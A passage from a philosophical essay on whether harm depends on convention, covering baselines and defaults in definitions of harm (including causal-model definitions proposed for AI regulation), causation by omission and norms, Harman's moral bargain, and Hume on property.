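The objection about yesterday's claim is weaker than it looks, because words that obviously depend on a comparison produce the same oddity. A man of five foot nine is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. "Yesterday I called him tall, and that was true, but he isn't tall" sounds terrible, yet few people would conclude that there is a single fact about whether he is tall. Anyone challenged would add "for a jockey". Norcross could say that people would likewise name a comparison in the case of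 the will if someone asked them, "Worse off than what?"

Contextualism is much less plausible in the coach's case. Suppose two of his friends are discussing how much more violent he was before the classes. The alternative they have in mind is a worse attack, so if salience alone determines the comparison, they speak truly when they say that he benefited the woman by choking her. Norcross thought this verdict preposterous when it followed from a comparison with the nearest possible world, and it is no more plausible here. He could answer that an alternative must be appropriate as well as salient. But he would then need a standard of appropriateness, and the obvious one is what the woman was entitled to, which was not to be attacked.

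Eggleston raises a similar worry by adding eleven buttons to the machine. Button 100 leaves the victim's agony as it would have been, and buttons 101 to 110 make it progressively worse. The visitor still presses 99. If contextualists say that she harms the victim, they must say so even though ten other buttons would have made things worse for him. If they say that the new buttons turn her act into a benefit, their verdict depends on buttons that nobody pressed. Eggleston admits that his dispute with Norcross is largely a clash of intuitions. But he thinks a theory needs much stronger support to overturn people's understanding of a word than to overturn their judgement about a particular case.

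Even if Norcross is right that claims of harm depend on the conversation, it does not follow that they depend on social convention. A man's friends can switch from discussing his investments to discussing his behaviour as a son without any custom changing, and a custom can change while the topic stays the same. Customs do influence which comparison people have in mind. Where eldest sons always inherit everything, an eldest son who gets half will think of the half he lost, and so will his listeners. But half an estate is less than all of it and more than nothing under any custom. On Norcross's view, what varies is which of these comparisons people are making when they use the word "harm".

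### A definition with a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) include the baseline in a mathematical definition of harm. They intend the definition for regulating autonomous systems, which have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. They note that the European Commission's proposed AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

Their definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that fix how some of them depend on others. One variable, *O*, stands for the outcome. Each outcome *o* has a utility *u*(*o*) between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), usually measured by how good it is for the person affected. The model also contains a default utility, *d*. Suppose that someone does *x* and the outcome is *o*. Then *x* harms the person if two conditions hold:

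- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- **H2.** There is an alternative act *x*′ and a better outcome *o*′, with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′), such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

The act *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** The actual outcome is no better than the outcome *o*″ that would really have followed from *x*′: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″).

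The better outcome in H2 need not be what would really have happened. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But their definition lets us keep some other facts as they actually were when we test whether the heart attack caused his death. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, it also harmed him.

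H3 matters when an act causes a bad outcome but prevents a worse one. In one example, Bob is in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, which steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures him. His utility is 0.5, and it would have been 0 if the car had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had not been injured. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob. If its only alternative was to hit the stationary car, it did not strictly harm him, because 0.5 is better than 0. Bob claims that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and his claim is true, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options belong in the model, and the definition doesn't settle their argument.

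The definition also clarifies Norcross's cases. The coach could have walked away, so it doesn't matter that he would probably have done something worse. In the case of the hundred buttons, whether the visitor harmed the victim depends on the default. If the default is freedom from pain, she did, as Norcross says. If it is the agony the victim was about to suffer, H1 fails and she did not, as Eggleston says.

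### The missing tip

Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. Beckers and colleagues think that he harms the waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Their definition compares the waiter's utility with a default. Suppose that his utility is 1 with a tip and 0.6 without one in both places. The default is 1 in the United States and 0.6 in much of Europe, so keeping the money leaves the waiter below the default only in the United States.

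| | United States | Much of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with a tip | 1 | 1 |
| Utility without a tip | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Default utility | 1 | 0.6 |
| H1: is the outcome below the default? | Yes, 0.6 < 1 | No, 0.6 = 0.6 |
| H2: did keeping the money cause a worse outcome? | Yes | Yes |
| H3: would tipping really have been at least as good for the waiter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Batman harm the waiter? | Yes | No |

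The causal facts are identical. Batman keeps the same money, and each waiter goes without the same amount. Only the default differs.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the definition to degrees of harm. The amount of harm is the default or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. On the figures above, Batman does 0.4 units of harm to the American waiter and none to the European one. In the paper's own version, Alice's bill is $100 and the customary tip is 20 per cent, so the default is 0.2, the utility of a $20 tip. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1 of it, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

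In this example, custom determines the exact amount of the default tip. Nothing about waiters' bodies or needs could explain why the threshold is a fifth of the bill rather than a tenth.

But the custom may be only a cause of the harm, as the rule of the road is a cause of a crash, and not what makes the missing tip a harm. Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for the high American default: the waiter's income depends substantially on tips, and he almost always gets one. The custom explains both facts.

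The utilities should reflect the waiter's dependence on tips. In much of the United States, employers can pay tipped staff a lower basic wage, so a missing tip may leave a waiter short of rent. If so, his utility without the tip should be lower than that of a European waiter on a full wage, perhaps 0.3 instead of 0.6. We assume that the loss matters equally to both waiters when we give them the same utilities, so need can't explain why Batman harms only one of them.

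The waiter's expectations are a better explanation, but expectations alone would often set the wrong default. A boy whose father beats him every evening expects to be beaten. If that expectation set his default, H1 would fail and the beatings would not harm him. Custom alone has the same problem. If masters in some trade customarily beat their apprentices, a default set by custom would imply that an ordinary beating doesn't harm an apprentice. In cases like these the default should be health and freedom from pain, which don't depend on custom.

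We can separate custom from expectation by considering cases where only one is present. Suppose a waiter in Paris has served Americans for years and has come to rely on their tips. A Parisian eats there and leaves no tip, which local custom allows. The waiter is disappointed, but the Parisian doesn't seem to have harmed him, any more than a passer-by harms a busker by walking on. Now suppose a Danish student waits tables for one evening in New York. She doesn't need the money and has never heard that Americans tip. A customer who knows the custom leaves nothing. He has probably wronged her, but it is hard to believe he has harmed her, since she is exactly as well off as she expected to be.

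If these judgements are right, the customer in the ordinary American case harms the waiter only because the waiter counts on the tip and custom makes it reasonable for him to do so. Harm here then depends constitutively on convention, because the Parisian waiter has the same expectation and the same loss, but without the custom he is not harmed. This dependence is limited, since the custom matters only by supporting an expectation that the waiter actually has. Someone who thinks that the customer did harm the Danish student would give custom a larger role.

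### Golf clubs and the choice of a default

A reasonable expectation need not come from a social custom. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman has harmed him. This seems wrong, because Batman has only failed to benefit Robin. Beckers and colleagues avoid the result by setting the default at Robin's utility without the clubs. Nothing in the story suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" them.

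They then change the story. Batman now plays golf for a living, Robin has long caddied for him and done the job well, and Batman has given him clubs each time a new season began. They think the default is now plausibly for Robin to receive clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them. Batman's own past conduct is enough to change the default, even if other golfers do nothing similar for their caddies.

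The phrase "entitled to expect" can mean that Robin has good evidence that the clubs are coming, or that he has a claim to them. Years of gifts clearly give him the evidence, but whether they also give him a claim is a moral question that can't be settled with a causal model.

Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general recipe for choosing defaults, because many factors can bear on the choice and reasonable people can disagree about it. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising her, the definition can represent their disagreement as one about the default. It can do the same when a hospital and a family disagree about whether an automated scan harmed a patient by missing an operable tumour.

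This is a fair defence of the definition as a way of describing disagreements, but it means that the definition doesn't select a baseline. Its users can set the default by any of those already discussed. In the tipping example, the default is the customary amount. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues consider whether a hospital may kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that all six people continue in their current state of health, which is the earlier-state baseline. With this default, the hospital harms the passer-by if it kills him, but harms nobody if it lets the five die.

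The same article has an example in which the default changes because of one patient's habits, without any change in convention. Medication would keep the patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure him completely, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability *p* of killing him. If the default is 1, medication does 0.5 units of harm and surgery an expected *p*, so surgery is less harmful as long as *p* is below 0.5. If he has long taken the medication and is used to it, Beckers and colleagues think that 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm and surgery an expected 0.5*p*, so medication is less harmful.

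Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. Suppose guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present costing between $15 and $20. On their account, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one within the range does neither. It is odd to say that a $12 present harms a child, which suggests that a default taken straight from etiquette can make "harm" cover breaches of etiquette.

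### Default actions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the default somewhere else. They compare what the agent did with a default *action* and measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken it:

harm = max{0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action)}

When it is uncertain what the default action would have led to, the formula averages this amount over the possibilities. It counts any gain as zero harm, so gains don't cancel losses.

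Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80 per cent survival rate, but it cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. They say that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. If the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, because half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated.

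In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues get different numbers for the same treatments. They take a cured patient as the default and compare each treatment both with the other and with no treatment. All deaths under Treatment 2 then count as harm, a rate of 20 per cent. Under Treatment 1, the deaths of patients whom Treatment 2 would have saved count as harm, a rate of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. They object to using "no treatment" as the default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody.

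Richens and colleagues can reply that "no treatment" is not always the right default. In their version of the golf clubs case, Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her clubs, since she has no obligation to give them away. But if she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, and she harms him by not doing so. They treat medical cases similarly. A doctor who gives no treatment harms a patient whom treatment would have saved, because the default is the treatment that medical guidelines require. A bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing only fails to benefit the patient, even if that patient dies of the same disease. As with the waiters, the verdicts differ because the agents owed different things, and professional rules help to settle what a doctor owes.

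The objection in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* concerns a doctor who prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the default action is whatever the guidelines recommend, she took the default action, so the formula compares her act with itself and gives a harm of zero.

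Richens and colleagues answer that the default action is only a baseline and need not be the proper or expected one. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, so to find out whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare taking it with not taking it. The harm is then greater than zero. This answers the objection, but it also means that we can't always rely on the guidelines, or any other norm, to supply the default. Richens and colleagues say that the person asking the question must choose it, and that "was this action harmful?" has no general answer without a baseline. Their view is close to Norcross's, except that they want people to state the comparison explicitly.

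They also have a strong objection to default utilities. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his account and steals some money, then his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount, so he has $1 again. If the default is the utility of having $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To get the right verdict, we would have to set the default above anything Bob ever had. With a default action, we compare Alice's theft with her leaving his money alone, and hold Eve's gift fixed.

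In another of their cases, Alice keeps her golf clubs rather than giving one to Bob, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If the default utility is high enough for Eve's robbery to harm Bob, then Alice also harms him by keeping her clubs, even though she owed him nothing. A single default utility describes how well off Bob should be, so it can't show that Eve and Alice owed him different things. A default action therefore seems better suited to harms that depend on what a particular agent owes, though a default utility works better for the allergic patient, who is badly off whatever the doctor was supposed to do.

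### Who sets the default in AI safety research

Richens and colleagues propose training AI systems to maximise utility minus a penalty for harm. They prove that such a system will never choose an action if another offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The proof holds whichever default action is used as the comparison, so it can't be used to choose between defaults. In their example of an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment, the default is to leave the investment unchanged. If Alice had paid an adviser to improve her returns, the adviser's actions might be compared with a more demanding default.

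Researchers have since chosen the default in different ways. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that narrow down the possible answers for an expert. The default is the expert deciding alone, so the system does harm only where the expert would have been right without it. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method searches for settings that stay within it. This default is easy to justify, since people usually want to know whether a new tool makes an expert's decisions worse. It also doesn't depend on what anyone considers customary.

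*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour, including its beliefs about the harm its decisions cause. It defines harm by comparing each decision with a baseline decision, *d*₀, and its main result is that observed behaviour limits what the system could believe about the difference. Whoever applies the result has to choose *d*₀, so two observers who agreed about everything a system had done could still attribute different beliefs about harm to it if they chose different baselines.

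In medicine the obvious default is the existing standard of care, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments with it one at a time can lead doctors in a circle. They describe three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, using invented figures:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
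| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with some side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes are ranked from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, multiple resistance, latent disease, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, so a hospital that only counts how many patients do better or worse has no reason not to adopt strong antibiotics, which then become the standard of care. At least half of patients do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the hospital can then switch to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Neither change harmed more patients than it helped,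 yet most patients end up worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

A standard of care depends partly on medical evidence and partly on which treatments a profession happened to adopt, and when. In this example, a doctor who offers weak antibiotics does more harm than good if the local standard is no treatment, but not if it is strong antibiotics, even though the drug and the patients are the same. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always produce a consistent ranking. If each outcome scores from 1 to 6 according to its rank, all three options average 3.5, so none is worse than another. They still define harm relative to the standard of care, but the standard no longer affects how the treatments rank.

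*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a customary default. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and the trained system may choose whatever works best on average even if it is bad for some people. Under the article's definition, given any two actions, the one that does better on average harms a person if the other would have given that person a better outcome. The baseline is the action that does worse on average, so nobody has to decide what people are entitled to expect. But this also removes the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them. If giving Robin the clubs did worse on average, because most people in his position don't play golf, then not giving them to him would count as harming him.

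By contrast, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the default by explicit agreement. It proposes pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions much as an insurer prices risk. The price depends on a comparison with a "safe default", the action that would serve the same purpose while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. A contract fixes this default in advance, and the operator can't change it after seeing the price. Otherwise an operator could choose whichever default made the agent's action look least harmful. The rule protects the insurer from the operator, but not people outside the contract, who may suffer the side effects and had no part in agreeing on the default.

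## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Someone can fall below a baseline without anyone having harmed them. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) defines harming people as causing them to be worse off. If the cause is an action, such as a shove, facts about bodies and forces seem to determine who caused what. But people are often blamed for harm because they did nothing.

### The gardener and everyone else

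Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* begins with a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. Most people would say the gardener's failure killed it. The plant would also have lived if the postman or a passer-by had watered it, but nobody says they killed it.

McGrath turned this puzzle into a dilemma in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002), in a chapter she later developed into the article "Causation by Omission" (2005). Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dries up and dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. If either man had watered the plant, it would have lived. Only Barry made a promise, but it is hard to see how a promise could make a *causal* difference. So it seems that either both omissions caused the plant's death, along with the omissions of billions of other people, or neither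 did. In general, there is either no causation by omission or far more of it than anyone supposes.

Philosophers have defended both options. David Lewis held that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, which makes Carlos a cause. Others hold that only events can be causes, and that not watering a plant is not an event. Still others hold that a cause must pass something physical, such as energy, to its effect. On either of these last two views, a father who lets his baby starve does not cause the baby's death.

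The law could punish him anyway. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, discusses the legal scholar Andrew Simester's view that omissions can be causes. Stark thinks this view needs a fuller explanation of why the law shouldn't treat omissions as a separate ground for holding people responsible for results.

Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation under which not acting can be a cause, so their definition of harm can cover Barry's broken promise. But that definition of causation also makes Carlos a cause if the model includes his option of watering the plant.

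### Hart and Honoré on the abnormal

Courts face this problem whenever they pick out the causes of an injury from everything that was necessary for it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts draw on distinctions people already make in everyday life. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) examines their claim that the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact, not of legal policy.

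One of their principles was that causes are abnormal. A fire in a cinema needs oxygen, but there is always oxygen in a cinema, so nobody calls it the cause. But if oxygen leaks into part of a laboratory that the staff keep free of it, and a fire starts, the oxygen is a cause. Their other main principle was that people tracing the causes of an injury often stop at somebody's voluntary act. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers argues that recent psychological experiments support both principles.

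Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, considers whether abnormality explains which omissions people count as causes. Flora waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour, then stops, and they die. Her failure to water them is abnormal because she usually does, while the other neighbours never have. But Beebee agrees with the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that what usually happens can't explain every case. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, people count his neglect as a cause even if he has always neglected the dog, because owners ought to look after their dogs. Likewise, if a park ranger with a legal duty to inspect trees doesn't inspect a rotten one and it crushes some rare flowers, people count her failure as a cause even on her first day at work.

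McGrath looked for a single notion to cover all such cases. Moral duty is too narrow, because an alarm clock that doesn't ring can cause someone to be late, and clocks have no duties. Reasonable expectation doesn't work either. Suppose that Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water a plant and then fabricates evidence that Iris will do it. It is then reasonable to expect Iris to water it, but if nobody does and the plant dies, Larry's failure is a cause of its death and Iris's is not.

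McGrath's own proposal uses the idea of what is *normal*, by which she means what is supposed to happen. Leaving aside a clause for longer causal chains, an omission causes an event if:

1. the omitted act would have prevented the event, and
2. if something had prevented the event, it would have been normal for an act of that kind to do so.

Barry was supposed to water the plant and Carlos wasn't, so only Barry's omission is a cause of its death. Normal here means what is supposed to happen, even if it rarely does. Tadpoles are supposed to grow into frogs, although most get eaten first. People set some of the standards, such as those for alarm clocks, and others come from nature, such as the standard that a heart should pump blood. A habit can also set a standard. If an environmentalist hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and one week forgets, his forgetting is a cause of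 its death. An omission needs to breach only one standard to count as a cause. Lying is normal for Larry, judging by his record, but he still breached the standard that goes with promising.

McGrath knew that many philosophers would find this absurd, because they think of causation as a natural relation, like gravity. She replied that her view does not make causation depend on people. If the April rains fail on an uninhabited plain, their absence still causes the plants there to die.

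### The missing pens

If McGrath is right about common sense, people's judgements about causes should change when a rule changes and nothing else does. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, tested this with a story about actions. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them but professors are not, and she has repeatedly reminded the professors of this. Both groups take pens anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

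Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did. Both had taken a pen, and people in both jobs usually did, so neither what they physically did nor how common it was can explain the difference. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgements can affect causal ones. But the rule in the story is an office rule, and the department could just as easily have reserved the pens for professors. The result may therefore show that people's causal judgements respond to fairly arbitrary rules.

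In 2009, Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe developed a general theory from such results. They proposed that, of the things an outcome depended on, people tend to pick out as causes those that departed from a norm. The norm may be statistical (what usually happens) or prescriptive (what ought to happen). They thought this made sense because people look for causes to know where to intervene. The obvious way to keep pens on the desk is to stop the professors from taking them.

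Randolph Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with omissions in 2013. In their story, Greta has a green light and Rachel has a red one. Neither brakes, and their cars collide. Participants were more willing to say that Rachel's not braking was a cause of the collision than that Greta's was.

This does not show that people refuse to count Greta's omission as a cause at all, which McGrath's proposal requires. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, therefore asked for yes-or-no answers. In their story, Zach is playing an invented game called Bash Ball and doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is, and the opponent knocks Harmon out of the game. Of the 29 participants who read that the rules allowed Zach to speak to Harmon, 21 said that his silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with only 7 of the 29 who read that the rules forbade it.

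In a further experiment with 65 participants, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate has put oil in it.

| | Oiling the machine is Janet's job only | Kate is Janet's backup |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's omission caused the breakdown | 96% agreed | 95% agreed |
| Kate's omission caused the breakdown | 21% agreed | 92% agreed |

This experiment is the more convincing of the two. A rule against speaking gives Zach a reason to keep quiet, so participants may have been excusing him. Kate is free to oil the machine in both versions and does not. Only her role differs, yet most participants who read that she was the backup called her omission a cause, while most who read the other version did not.

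### Causes, explanations and blame

These experiments show how people use the word "caused", but they don't settle what caused what, because norms might affect people's judgements about causes even if they don't affect causation itself.

Lewis and Jonathan Bennett suggested that Carlos's omission did cause the plant to die, and that nobody mentions it because it would be pointless. McGrath objected that Alice, if asked, would say that Carlos did not cause the plant to die, and would believe it. The answers about Kate support McGrath here, since the experimenters raised the question themselves and most participants still said no.

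Beebee prefers the other option, on which omissions never cause anything. She distinguishes causing an event from explaining it. We can explain an event by describing its causal history, including what was missing from it. It is true that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them, although her omission didn't cause their death. It is equally true that they died because *you* didn't water them, but saying so would mislead someone who wanted to know whom to blame. On Beebee's view, norms help to determine which true explanations are worth giving, and people mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one.

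She also gives two arguments against making causation itself depend on norms. First, people disagree about which side effects a drug company should have foreseen, so whether its failure to warn patients caused their illness would depend on whose standards we used. Second, suppose Flora regularly does favours for her neighbours but always stops after a month. There seems to be no answer to whether it is normal for her to stop watering their orchids after thirty days, so there would be no answer to whether her stopping caused the orchids' death.

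McGrath can explain Flora's case, because a month of watering sets a standard, and breaching one standard is enough for causation. The drug company is harder for her, because if there is no fact about what it should have foreseen, then on her theory there may be no fact about whether its silence made anyone ill. Beebee's own view also has a problem, since she has to say that the father who let his baby starve did not cause the baby's death. She could still say that the baby died because he didn't feed it, which may be enough for a court or a grieving family.

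Psychologists have a different version of this worry. Mark Alicke argues that participants exaggerate Professor Smith's causal role because they want to blame him. Knobe (2010), in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, describes a more general view, on which people's basic ability to judge causes is purely scientific but other factors interfere with it. The wording of the experiments partly supports the idea that blame interferes, because "Professor Smith caused the problem" sounds like an accusation. But blame can't explain every case. Beebee gives the example of a geranium that survives a London winter because there is no frost. People count the absence of frost as a cause, but not the absence of geranium-eating koalas, even though nobody is praising or blaming the weather.

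This dispute matters less for harm than one might expect. Northcott treats every claim of harm as a claim that one thing rather than another caused someone to be in one condition rather than another. Context supplies the alternatives, and once they are fixed, whether the person was harmed is as objective as any claim about what would have happened otherwise. He allows readers to replace "causation" with "causal explanation" throughout. If either Barry or Carlos had watered the plant, Alice would still have it. On this view, Barry's promise explains why we ask about him and not about Carlos, but it doesn't make the answer true.

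### Harman's bargain

Even if the father caused the baby's death, he may not have done the same kind of thing as a father who poisons his child. McGrath points out that people can cause an outcome by allowing it to happen. If a bodyguard doesn't bother to catch a stone flying towards his client, his failure is a cause of the bruise, but he has allowed the injury rather than inflicted it. Most people think throwing the stone is worse, and that the duty not to harm others is generally stronger than the duty to help them.

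In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that this difference is the result of a bargain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society's morality rests on a tacit agreement, which its members keep adjusting as they deal with one another.
2. The members differ in wealth and strength, and they accept only what they have reason to accept.
3. Anyone can be attacked or robbed, so rich and poor alike gain from an agreement not to harm each other.
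4. A strong duty to help would mainly benefit the poor and weak. The rich and strong would do most of the helping and seldom need help themselves.
5. The likely compromise is therefore a strong duty not to harm and a much weaker duty to help.

The bargain would explain why people think that a doctor may not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs, which is hard to explain if only the number of survivors matters. It would also explain why there is any duty to help at all, since the poor have some bargaining power. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (online 2009), Harman concludes more generally that "all of morality consists in conventions" produced by continual tacit bargaining. He adds that this does not make every society's arrangements just, because we can judge another society by our own principles.

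The rules for rescue fit his argument quite well. English law generally doesn't require a bystander to save a stranger from drowning in a pond, but the law of the sea requires a ship's master to help people in distress. A rich shipowner's vessel can sink as easily as a poor fisherman's, so the strong have much more reason to accept a duty to help at sea than on land. But there is often only one ship near enough to help, which seems a good reason for the duty whether or not anyone bargained for it.

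In *Relativism and Rights*, Lomasky (1980) doubts that the bargain would turn out as Harman says. Harman treats the rich as the strong because they can afford armies, but the poor usually outnumber them, and numbers are also a source of strength. Infants have nothing to bargain with, yet people regard killing them as a serious harm. Harman's own example of the doctor is also a problem for him, because the rich get organ diseases about as often as the poor and so should be more willing to share organs than money.

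The objection about infants is strong, though Harman could reply that their parents bargain for them. The objection about organs is weaker, because Harman's bargainers know their own circumstances and most of them are healthy. A healthy person would have good reason to reject a rule that allowed doctors to kill him for his kidneys.

The difference between harming and not helping may also be justified without appeal to a bargain. In *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), Lomasky suggested that it follows from natural rights of the kind John Locke defended, which people have simply because they are human. Someone who stabs a stranger violates the stranger's rights, but someone who doesn't give him money generally does not. Lomasky admits that he only sketched this theory. He claims only that it explains the difference at least as well as Harman's theory does, so the difference gives us no reason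 to prefer Harman's. Fiona Woollard has since justified the difference by appeal to what belongs to people. McGrath doubts that there is a general difference to justify, arguing that making something bad happen is not in itself worse than allowing it.

Lomasky adds that a bargain might explain why people hold a moral belief without justifying it. If the poor learned that the duty to help them was weak only because the rich had refused to accept a stronger one, they would probably lose confidence that harming really is worse than not helping. Harman replied that this reaction assumes relativism is false. That seems right, but he was offering the bargain as the best explanation of what people believe, and many believe that harming would be worse whatever anyone had agreed to.

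Even if Harman is right about the bargain, he has explained the strength of a duty, but he hasn't shown that harm is conventional. The bargainers have to know what would harm them before they negotiate. A rich man agrees to a rule against stabbing because he already has a reason to avoid being stabbed. If the agreement determined what counted as harm, he would have no reason to care about its terms.

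The agreement could still determine which setbacks the duty covers. Lomasky quotes Harman's remark that a trader who raises prices makes things more expensive for others "without harming them in the relevant sense". Under a different agreement, the duty might have covered high prices too, and a society that condemned profiteering would hold that the trader had wronged the customers. The customers have less money either way. In Feinberg's terms, the agreement would affect which setbacks are wrongs, but not which events are setbacks.

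Harman's bargain also isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. Lewis required people to have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, but in Harman's bargain the poor want a stronger duty to help and the rich do not. The agreement is closer to Hume's idea of convention.

### Habits, duties and conventions

These theories appeal to several kinds of norms, most of which would not make causing harm a matter of convention. When Flora stops watering the orchids, she departs from her own habit, which nobody else has to share or expect her to keep. A frost-free winter in London is unusual because of the climate. If causal claims depended only on statistical normality, they would depend on how often things happen, which is a natural fact, although somebody has to decide how often something must happen to count as normal.

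The man with the sick dog breaches a moral duty. Whether this makes his causal role conventional depends on where moral duties come from. If Harman is right, they come from tacit agreements. But someone who thinks an animal's suffering gives its owner a reason to act, regardless of any agreement, can accept everything McGrath says about the case without treating the man's causal role as conventional.

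Conventions matter in the case of Greta and Rachel. If red had meant "go" and green "stop", and both women had still driven on without braking, Greta would have been the one who should have stopped. Participants would presumably have picked out her failure to stop, even though the cars, the speeds and the injuries would have been the same.

The UK Supreme Court decided a similar case in 2013. A man named Hughes was driving safely but without insurance when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on, and the other driver died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured. The Court ruled in his favour, holding that he could have caused the death only if his driving was at fault in some way. Convention determines which side of the road is the wrong one. If the rule had been reversed and the cars had followed the same paths, Hughes would have been the driver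 at fault.

In such cases, who caused the harm depends constitutively on convention, at least if norms are part of causation and don't just guide our explanations. But a death on the road is equally bad for the person who dies whichever driver caused it. The dependence may also be limited in the way Ferreira described, because drivers would have a duty not to endanger each other even without the rule of the road, which specifies how to carry out that duty.

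McGrath's theory limits the role of convention in another way, because an omission needs to breach only one standard to be a cause. A new custom can therefore add causes but can't remove any that depend on another standard. Suppose a village's custom leaves feeding infants entirely to mothers. While one mother is ill, her baby goes hungry because the father, who has plenty of food, doesn't feed it. He hasn't breached the custom, but if he has a moral duty to feed his child whatever the custom is, his omission is still a cause of the baby's hunger.

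## Property, personal space and what counts as interference

A woman picks an apple from the tree in her garden, then leans over the fence and picks one from her neighbour's tree, which is the same age and variety. Her arm makes the same movement both times, and each tree loses one apple. But she interferes with her neighbour only when she takes his apple, even if he has more than he can eat and never notices it is gone.

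In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that he may eat from one tree, but that it would be a crime to touch the fruit of another tree of the same species ten paces away. Someone who examined only the trees would find this rule as baseless as a religious ban on certain meats. Hume thought the difference was that society needs rules of property but not the ban.

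### Hume on possessions and bodies

In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume starts from how much human beings need and how poorly nature equips them to get it. People do better by living together, but then they can take one another's things. Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can destroy someone's bodily advantages, for example by breaking his arm, but can't acquire them. Possessions, such as a coat, are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and there are never enough to go round.

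In Hume's account, possessions cause most quarrels because they are less secure than the advantages of mind and body. His remedy is a convention by which everyone leaves others in possession of what they have, which makes external goods nearly as secure. People don't own what they hold until such a convention exists. It requires no promises, just as two people can row a boat together without promising to. Hume thought that people had settled on gold and silver as money, and on the meanings of words, in the same way.

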